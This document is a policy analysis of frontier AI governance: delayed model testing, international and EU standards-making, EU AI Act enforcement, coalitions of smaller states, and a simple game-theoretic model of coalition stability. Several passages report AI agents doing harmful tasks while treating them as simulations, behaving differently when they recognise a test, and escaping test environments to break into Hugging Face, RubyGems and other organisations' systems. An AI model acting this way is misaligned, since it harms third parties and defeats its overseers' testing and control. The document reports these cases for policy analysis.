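Tests of released models come too late to influence the decision to release them. They are still useful to a hospital choosing a product six months later, and to the developer, who can correct the next version. They are much less useful for a dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

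Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the 2025 agent exercise, one agent carried out a request to invent an identity and apply for a social security number, while describing the task as a simulation and urging responsible use. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English across the two models. These agents did harmful things partly because they seemed to believe nothing was real, so a test can overstate danger. It can also understate danger if a model behaves better under observation, which is the usual fear.

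More realistic tests help. Singapore and South Korea used widely available software tools, adjusted dates and disguised file locations that would have revealed the simulation, but Baek and colleagues still saw agents react to being in one. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and NAAIMES describes measuring this as an open research problem. For now, a good result shows that a model behaved safely under the test conditions, which may be weaker evidence than a government wants.

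The objection about access applies most directly to countries without a frontier lab. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

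*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was probably closer to six weeks, because Mythos 5.1 had come out on 1 September without British testing. The reversal allows companies to share their models but doesn't require them to.

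A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the US government then forbade a developer to share the model for testing, the developer would have to stay out of the British market or break one country's rules. Such a law would give Britain some leverage but could not guarantee access.

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill might also be reluctant to publish bad news. The UK institute's published findings on Mythos are some evidence against this, although Anthropic was itself advertising how dangerous the model was. Stronger evidence would be a report that embarrassed a developer just before a profitable launch.

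Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that doesn't rely on early access, such as developing Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. Other countries can also make themselves less dependent on early access by practising on open-weight models. A team that has already built its tasks, trained its reviewers and tested its scoring can start testing a closed model the day it goes on sale, even if the developer refused to share it beforehand.

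## Whether standards and market rules change what developers do

An AI safety institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A regulator that controls a large market has more leverage. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and fine companies that break its rules. So far it has mostly used these powers to ask questions. Developers have handed over documents and filed at least one incident report, but there is little sign yet that European law has changed how they train or test frontier models. Technical standards have affected developers even less, because the standards written for the EU's AI law mainly concern products such as hiring software and medical devices.

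### How an international AI standard is made

Most international AI standards come from a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Two standards organisations in Geneva, ISO and the IEC, set it up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI, and not governments or companies. The American body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, according to ISO. A standard usually takes two or three years and goes through four steps:

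1. A member proposes a new standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. A working group of those experts writes a draft, and the committee circulates it for comments until most objections are settled.
3. National bodies vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
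4. If the text then changes in substance, members vote once more on a final version before ISO publishes it.

Every country has one vote, so Ireland's counts as much as the United States' does. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, which have a duty to vote, and 16 observers. If only those 31 had voted on a draft, eight votes against would have blocked it. Outside organisations such as the OECD and Consumers International can read the committee's documents and comment, but they can't vote.

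A developer can ignore an ISO standard unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

### European standards and their legal force

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the standards for the EU's AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. Larger countries' votes carry more weight, so Germany's vote counts for much more than Estonia's. Members first vote and comment on a draft in a public enquiry, and normally hold a second, formal vote on the finished text.

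The result can become a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are then legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks the text against the law and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can therefore refuse a text that every national body has approved.

EN 18286, the first of these standards to get through the process, describes a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to design, check and correct its products. It applies to makers of "high-risk" AI systems. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, but the public enquiry on this one did not begin until 30 October 2025 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*).

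By then CEN and CENELEC had decided to speed up the work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reports that small groups of "already active experts" would finish the delayed drafts, and that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus. It would also hurt small countries. They can contribute through comments, since one person can write good ones, but companies will build their compliance systems around the first version.

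EN 18286 seems to have had a formal vote anyway, as CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows one closing on 11 June 2026. The entry lists the standard as "Not Harmonized", but Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* calls it harmonised and in force since 14 October. A company that wants the legal presumption of conformity can check whether the Official Journal lists the standard's reference.

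### What a small delegation can do

Experts have settled most of the wording by the time countries vote, so a small country has more influence if it supplies the editor, who drafts the text and proposes an answer to each comment, or the convenor, who runs the working group. David Filip, a researcher in Dublin, convened SC 42's group on trustworthiness when it wrote ISO's 2020 overview of trustworthy AI. Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat of JTC 21.

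These posts give a country a chance to influence standards, but holding one doesn't prove that it did. Convenors are supposed to be neutral, and it is hard to trace any clause of an AI standard to Ireland or Denmark. The best-documented case of a small state shaping a technical text is still Sweden, whose scientists proposed and then chaired the group that designed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban.

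Large companies can pay people to attend standards meetings for years, and a multinational can have employees in several national delegations at once. A ministry that sends one official can follow perhaps two documents. A complainant to the European Ombudsman had questioned the Commission about the range of experts in JTC 21 and the committee's transparency. Smith counts 17 outside organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, that can comment on the committee's drafts as partners or liaisons. For a country with only two experts, the best plan is probably to assign both to one text and have them offer to edit it.

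Publishing a finished standard takes much less work. Estonia's standards body, EVS, has issued EN 18286 under its own name, and its *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* recommends the standard to companies as a clearer route to compliance. Every CEN member has to adopt European standards, so this doesn't show that Estonia influenced the text.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

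For the models underneath these products, the EU relies on the AI Act itself and a voluntary code. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also notify the Commission, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

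The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts and published by the Commission in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under this chapter, developers decide in advance which risks they will not accept, test each model against those limits and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. They also promise to reassess the risks after a serious incident.

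The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes the company's complaint that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". TechInformed reported that no Chinese company was on the original list, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has joined since.

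A company that refuses to sign the GPAI Code of Practice must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the code, which makes enforcement more predictable for them.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For OpenAI, with estimated annualised revenue of $25 billion, the maximum would be about $750 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says that the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and ranks its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed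 over frontier AI.

The European Commission has few people to use its enforcement powers. Its AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission has proposed hiring another 38. It prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" with the developer and use its formal powers only if that is not enough, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

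### Delays and the first enforcement steps

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to the late standards.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the July 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
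| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The same law gave the AI Office more power over chatbots and other systems that a company builds on its own model. Officials can enter the company's premises and seal its records, but only in the EU, and the American labs do most of their research elsewhere.

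The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and are a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Companies with the most advanced models had to answer extra questions about systemic risk.

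The requests followed accidents that summer. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its own models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews article, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

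These cases exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act regulates models that a company places on the market, and exempts research and development before that. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's position that the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation and that its use against unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission's reading is easier to defend for a model that later goes on sale than for one that is never released. If a court rejected that reading, the Act would leave out much of the pre-release stage, which supporters of outside pressure consider the most dangerous.

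### Why a European rule might change products elsewhere

When a large market sets conditions for entry, a company can stay out, make a separate version for that market, or change its product everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the last response the Brussels effect. EU law made USB-C charging ports compulsory for new phones from the end of 2024, and Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C worldwide in 2023. Meta, by contrast, withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

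Whether an AI rule changes what developers do in other countries depends a lot on what it covers. Training a frontier model costs so much that no developer would train one for Europe and another for everyone else, so a rule about training would apply worldwide in practice. So would a rule about protecting the model from theft, since a stolen copy is equally dangerous wherever it was stolen. Developers can easily vary release dates, features and content filters by country, and paperwork even more easily. A risk report written for EU regulators makes a model safer in Kenya only if the developer finds a problem while writing it and then fixes it.

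Leicht, who is sceptical of outside pressure, accepts this mechanism. He argues that conditions for entering a vital market are in effect rules about development, because building a separate product for that market isn't feasible. He doubts whether Europe would enforce a rule that seriously hurt an American developer.

### Leicht's objection and California's law

Leicht expects Washington's help to let developers escape the burdensome rules, which would leave mostly transparency rules. He questions whether Europe's transparency rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

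California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. These duties overlap heavily with those in the European code. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the law does not let the state demand access to a model or order it off the market. American states may move ahead of Europe in regulating unreleased models. A legal commentary in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that an Illinois law explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

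So Europe mainly adds the power to compel developers, which matters little if Leicht is right about how the Commission would behave under pressure.

The record so far is mixed. Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission fined Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025 and opened a new investigation into its chatbot Grok the next month, while the US government was pressing the EU to roll back its digital rules. Soares reported that the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". The Commission still began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, as planned. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

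So Europe doesn't always give in, but it imposed those fines under other laws, for conduct in advertising, account verification and competition. Leicht's prediction concerns AI rules that become burdensome, and answering a questionnaire is a small burden for a company of OpenAI's size. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement, a period ending by early February 2027, would probably set the tone for years.

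### What developers have done differently

The best evidence of changed behaviour is an incident report that OpenAI sent to the European Commission. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues, by contrast, that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. If Hennis is right, the Act has made a developer more open than it had to be. Still, a developer gives up little by reporting an accident that is already public.

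OpenAI didn't do the same for another incident, in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no formal report. The article adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote on 30 November in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

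It is similarly unclear whether rules lead developers to give regulators access to their models. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before August, while the Commission still could not require it. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, expected access to become mandatory "where necessary" after that. Anthropic may have wanted to please its future regulator. But it was also sharing Mythos with dozens of other organisations, so it might well have made the offer even if there had been no law.

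None of these cases shows a developer changing how it trains or tests its models. The signatures on the code are also weak evidence of such changes, because the leading American labs already had their own safety frameworks.

An order that delayed a company's work would be a much better test. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. If the restriction covered models still in testing, a company would have to change what it did in its American labs to comply, and it would lose time to its competitors. Compliance would be strong evidence against Leicht's view, which would gain support if the Commission backed down after Washington complained. Pandit also notes that a company might evade such an order by claiming that it had shut the model down and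 was now using another.

### Adopting rules written in Brussels

Some countries outside the EU have little choice about following its rules. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most single-market law through the European Economic Area without voting on it, and candidates for EU membership must align their laws with the EU's before they join. Other countries could choose to copy the Act.

If a small country matched its rules to the EU's, its exporters would gain most, because a company that already meets EU rules could sell at home and in Europe with one compliance system. Officials could reuse the Commission's guidance and the EU's code of practice. They would also ask frontier developers for documents that already exist, which a small country is more likely to get than documents written specially for it.

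But the country would have no vote on later changes. One that had copied the original dates for high-risk systems would have had to choose in July 2026 between hurriedly amending its own law and enforcing duties before the standards for them were ready. The country would also lack the AI Office's bargaining power. The Commission can order a model withdrawn from a market of about 450 million people, while a developer that receives the same order from a country of five million may simply stop selling there.

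Copying the EU AI Act may add little to frontier safety. If European rules change models worldwide, hospitals in Chile or Kenya will get the safer version whether or not their parliaments pass a similar law. A smaller market is unlikely to change what developers do if the EU can't. The case for adoption then rests on trade and on protecting people at home from harmful uses.

Singapore instead builds on existing law and adds voluntary guidance, continuing tests and a set of assurance tools called AI Verify, according to *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026). It can update this guidance whenever it learns more, without waiting for a foreign legislature. But officials cannot use voluntary guidance to make a reluctant developer hand over a model.

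A country can also influence the European rules without joining the EU. The standards bodies of Britain, Switzerland, Norway, Turkey and Serbia all belong to CEN, so their experts can help draft the technical standards that their exporters will have to follow. For now, this gives them more influence over medical devices and hiring software than over frontier models.

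## Whether coalitions of non-frontier states hold together

Small states have little leverage over developers on their own, so they have reason to act together. Many did so between September and November 2026, when leaders and ministers from 24 countries signed one or both of two statements on frontier AI. Neither statement is binding, and the signatories have had to give up almost nothing to stay in. It is still unclear whether such a coalition would survive serious pressure from Washington.

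### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The first statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 21 September at the UN General Assembly, and the President of Finland's office published the full text. It refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and broke into real computer systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. The signatories made three requests:

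1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

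The leaders addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory. They did not promise to pass laws requiring it themselves. They set no deadline and offered no money for the institution.

The original list has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Eleven of the states are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

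Press counts differ slightly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which makes 21 names without the Commission's president. The Call also stayed open to other leaders, so a new signature could explain the difference, and later counts may be higher.

The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, as Stanciuc points out. No signatory can therefore order a frontier lab to do anything at its headquarters, though the EU can set conditions for selling in its market. Conjecture and ControlAI's proposed agreement would also need countries with 20% of the world's population, and the Call's supporters have less than 10%, even if the whole EU is included.

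### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, nine states joined a smaller group that included companies by signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), according to the text on the Dutch government's website. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had already signed the Call, but Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone had not.

The nine companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The list includes two leading frontier labs, which is an advantage over the Call, which asked companies to act but did not get any of them to agree. But Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

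The Declaration has no budget, deadline or penalty, but its commitments vary a lot in strength. The verbs show which ones a government could later hold a company to.

| Subject | What the signatories wrote | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | They "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Firm, but undated |
| Shutting models down | Developers "commit to implement" ways to do this, including during training and internal use | Firm, but undated |
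| Whistleblowers | Policy makers "commit to offer" secure and confidential channels | Firm, but undated |
| Common evaluation framework | They are "committed to establishing" one, building on existing frameworks | Firm aim, with no content yet |
| Outside evaluation of models | Developers will support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices" | Developers can decide |
| Incident reporting | They "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring a cooperation mechanism | Not a commitment to act |

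Publishing evaluation results would probably help other countries most. If institutes report their results in the same format, a health ministry in Chile can compare two models without testing either. The signatories plan a public repository, which could include testing tools and protocols. They also mention NAAIMES, the network of national institutes, as a way to make results comparable. But each institute decides what counts as sensitive, and the results that matter most for security are the most likely to be withheld.

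The promise about shutdowns is notable because it covers models that are still in training or used only inside the company. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such models. A voluntary promise is a poor replacement for a law, and outsiders would struggle to check this one, but by making it two leading labs have publicly accepted that controls should begin before release.

The wording on outside evaluation is much weaker. A developer that already shares its models with a few chosen testers can say it is following "existing practices" and change nothing. Britain's institute had lost early access to new American models for several weeks before the Declaration, and the text would not prevent a repeat. The signatories did promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that promise has force only where such standards exist.

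### Britain and Canada

Two-country agreements are easier to make. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their AI safety institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes working on compatible security standards, sharing more information, and regularly discussing frontier models and how to test them. The two governments will only "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations, and they announced no funding or dates.

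The partnership could still be useful without those things. Canada has strong AI researchers and Britain has experienced testers, so each can benefit from the other immediately, without waiting for a third country to join. If one side stops contributing, the other will notice and can stop too. It is much harder to tell who is doing the work in a group of twenty.

But the partnership gives neither country any new power over developers. It also isn't fully independent of Washington, because some sensitive information will travel through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That channel is sensible for sharing warnings about cyberattacks, but it would be awkward for discussing how to respond if the United States cut off access to a model.

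Canada has also tried to gather a larger group. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, hosted a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, three days before the Call appeared.

### Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Both superpowers are building coalitions, and they can offer members more than a statement. The American coalition, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models. Lokmat Times' *‘Pax Silica' declaration aims to counter China’s growing AI ambitions* (2025) reported that seven countries, including Japan, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore, signed its declaration in December 2025. By October 2026, the declaration had 25 signatories.

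The EU joined in late June after France at first opposed it. Brookings takes this as a sign of European disunity and argues that middle powers default to a framework from Washington when they have not built their own.

The declaration isn't binding, but members can invest together in AI projects. A larger group of 35 countries has signed a looser statement on "AI opportunity". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes that statement as part of the American effort to get allies to use American AI. One former US official told Axios that much of the world would probably still prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

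China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 together with a thirteen-point plan for governing AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 governments signed its founding agreement, and it will be based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping has used it to promote Chinese open-weight models, which members can run without asking an American company. The Chinese offer may have limits too, because Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its best models.

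In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries. The Reuters report, which TechCentral republished, quotes the draft as saying that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official explained the letter's purpose by saying "you can't have it both ways". The draft had no date, and the State Department would not comment on it. The department had still not sent the letter by 9 November.

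WAICO is the obvious target, but the draft never mentions China. Brookings therefore warns that "duplicative" is broad enough to include coalitions with no connection to it. This matters because many of the countries trying to cooperate on AI safety also signed the Pax Silica declaration. Australia, Singapore and Kazakhstan signed it as well as the Call, and Britain and Japan signed it as well as the Paris declaration.

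Sharing evaluation results would hardly duplicate a supply-chain agreement, so Washington would have to stretch the meaning of "duplicate" to object to the Paris Declaration. Buying chips together or jointly owning a frontier lab would be much closer to what Pax Silica does. The countries would then have to guess how Washington would interpret its letter, and that uncertainty may discourage cautious governments more than a precise threat would.

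Some countries would rather not choose between the United States and China. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that Southeast Asian governments can keep dealing with both if they organise themselves better. Public opinion can also limit which agreements a government signs. In August, people marched in Manila to protest against Pax Silica.

### Kazakhstan, which joined everything

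Kazakhstan is the hard case for predicting which coalitions will last, because it is the only country known to belong to both superpowers' groups. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, and the government said Kazakhstan was the first country in the region to sign. Three weeks later, Kazakhstan became a founding member of WAICO. In September its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the Call.

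The Kazakh government has practical reasons for this. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and the government hopes AI will become an export industry. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* describes how much of the necessary technology is American. Both national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence. An American company, Firebird, is due to supply a planned $10 billion data-centre site with 100,000 processors. Two of the main Kazakh-language models build on models that Meta published.

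Kazakhstan also partners with China. It launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office, according to the Kazakh presidency's website.

In an opinion piece for the Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), Allen Alekeyev argues that Kazakhstan's government gives each superpower a different role, offering Beijing an institutional presence and Washington a place to promote its preferred norms, such as the voluntary safety rules that six American companies signed at the White House in September. Alekeyev thinks a country that can't make the core technology can still influence rules and institutions, because these are not yet settled.

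So far the approach has worked. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan pushed back against the draft letter. Uzbekistan has joined only the Chinese group but also wants closer cooperation with the United States. Kazakhstan also has bargaining power because Washington wants its critical minerals to reduce US dependence on China.

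But the real test has not come, because the State Department has not sent the letter. If it does, it can put pressure on Kazakhstan without cancelling anything. Slow processing of the next chip licence would delay the data centres, as it delayed the first supercomputer.

Tokayev's signature on the Call is therefore weak evidence of what Kazakhstan would do if membership conflicted with its other interests. Kazakhstan would probably support incident reporting and shared tests. It would be much less likely to join a trade restriction against American developers while waiting for 100,000 American processors. A coalition can welcome such a member, but it would be risky to adopt a plan that fails if that one member leaves.

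### A simple model of joining and leaving

An example with invented numbers shows why a coalition's size and rules matter so much. Eight states could join a coalition that needs five members to succeed. Each member contributes 3. If at least five join, all eight states gain 10, including those that stayed out, as they would if the coalition made a frontier model safer for everyone.

A state's best choice depends on what the other seven do:

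| Other states that join | Result of joining | Result of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | −3 | 0 | Stay out |
| 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | Join |
| 5 to 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 | Stay out |

A state has a reason to join only if it expects exactly four others to join, because its membership then decides the outcome. Such a state is called pivotal. If three or fewer others join, the coalition fails even with one more member, and that member loses the 3 it paid. If five or more others join, the coalition succeeds anyway, so the state does better by staying out and keeping its money.

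The model therefore has two kinds of stable outcome. Either nobody joins and everyone gets 0, or exactly five join. In the second case the five members get 7 each and the three outsiders get 10 each, for a total of 65.

The better outcome is difficult to reach because each state has to know who the five will be. A state that is unsure should join only if it sees more than a 30% chance of being pivotal, since it gives up 3 for certain and gains 10 only if it is pivotal. If it thinks the other seven will each join independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly four of them join, making it pivotal, is at most about 29%. No state would then join, even though all eight would be better off if five did.

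This is a good argument for summits and public statements, even empty ones, because they let governments find out who is interested and agree on who goes first. Governments learn less from them when signing requires nothing, since a government that would never contribute 3 can sign too.

Now suppose an outside power wants to stop a coalition of exactly five. A member gets 7 if it stays and 0 if it leaves, so any offer worth more than 7 will persuade it to leave. The outside power needs to persuade only one member, so it can destroy benefits worth 65 by offering slightly more than 7.

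A threat works the same way. If the outside power can punish members by more than 7, even a pivotal state is better off not joining. The outside power can also combine a reward with a threat, such as a gain of 4 for leaving and a loss of 4 for staying. A government that controls both chip licences and investment could do this easily.

Extra members don't automatically make the coalition safer. If six states join, any one of them can leave without causing a failure and improve its result from 7 to 10. That would leave five members, and one more departure would make the coalition fail.

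Two changes to the rules would help. Members could pay at the start and get no refund, as Anton Leicht proposes for his joint frontier lab. A member that has already spent its 3 would give up the full 10 by leaving, so the outside offer would have to exceed 10. Paying at the start would make leaving harder but joining riskier, because a state would lose its money if too few others followed.

The coalition could also restrict its benefits to members. A state that stayed out would then get 0 instead of 10, and each of the eight states would want to join if it expected at least four others to join. An outside power would have to buy off four of the eight members to make the coalition fail. Buying them off would cost more than 28 instead of just over 7, as long as each member expected the others to stay.

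A coalition can reserve test results, trained staff, computing power and early warnings for its members, but a safer frontier model benefits everybody who uses it. Coalitions that put pressure on developers therefore have the worst free-rider problem, while those that share capability have a milder one. Making test results public, as the Paris signatories plan to do, helps other countries but gives them less reason to contribute to the testing.

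The model omits important differences between states. If the Netherlands left a coalition that was threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, the threat could not be carried out however many other members remained, so an outside power trying to break up the coalition would start with the Dutch. Governments also deal with each other for decades, and one that breaks a promise on AI may find its partners less helpful over trade or defence, which makes defection less attractive than in a game played once.

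### Sceptics and the case for waiting for a crisis

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that the wider effort to organise middle powers can succeed. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published after the November summit of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents in Shenzhen, argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. In the model, dependence increases what an outside power can offer or threaten. If AI keeps increasing that dependence, coalitions that barely hold now will become easier to break.

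Other sceptics think the problem lies among the middle powers themselves. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, concludes from history that these countries lack the shared ideology that would keep a deeper alliance together. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* adds that even countries that want more autonomy may not trust each other enough to pool resources or accept common rules. Its example is the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose members dislike the American-led order but have no common project to replace it.

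These objections apply most strongly to a general alliance. A coalition with a single technical task needs much less agreement. The scientists who designed the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban shared no ideology, but they had a narrow task and 20 years to finish it. A coalition working on AI may not have that long. Bremmer (2026) warns that if middle powers delay, the United States and China will tie developing countries into bilateral deals on infrastructure and digital systems.

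*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues at Chatham House, accepts much of this pessimism but draws a different conclusion. It argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible in normal conditions. The United States sees no reason to limit its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology and have become less keen on strict rules.

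A serious accident or attack could change that, because governments would have to decide quickly and would find it harder to block an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international agreement on safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which produced new capital rules for banks and the Financial Stability Board. They also cite the 2017 WannaCry attack, after which several governments strengthened their cyber agencies.

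Suppose, in the model, that a crisis convinces governments that success is worth 30 instead of 10, while the burden of joining stays at 3. An uncertain state should then join if it sees a 10% chance of being pivotal, instead of 30%. An outside offer would have to exceed 27 to buy off a pivotal member. States would still gain by free-riding, though, so fear alone wouldn't determine which of them should bear the burden.

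Preparation matters because the opportunity may be short. The Financial Stability Board grew out of an existing forum, and the committee that wrote the new capital rules was already more than thirty years old. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to agree on red lines and draft treaty text in advance, in separate parts that they can adopt quickly. They also want AI safety institutes to have money and a legal mandate to act in an emergency under defined conditions. Companies and governments would need working procedures for shutting down a model or installing a fix.

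The historical cases are better evidence for preparation than for a coalition without the superpowers. The Soviet Union and the United States both backed the agreements on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl, and the United States took part in the banking reforms. WannaCry mostly led to stronger national agencies, which a country can build without a coalition. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and they treat the response to COVID-19 as a warning because governments acted separately even though the danger was obvious to all of them.

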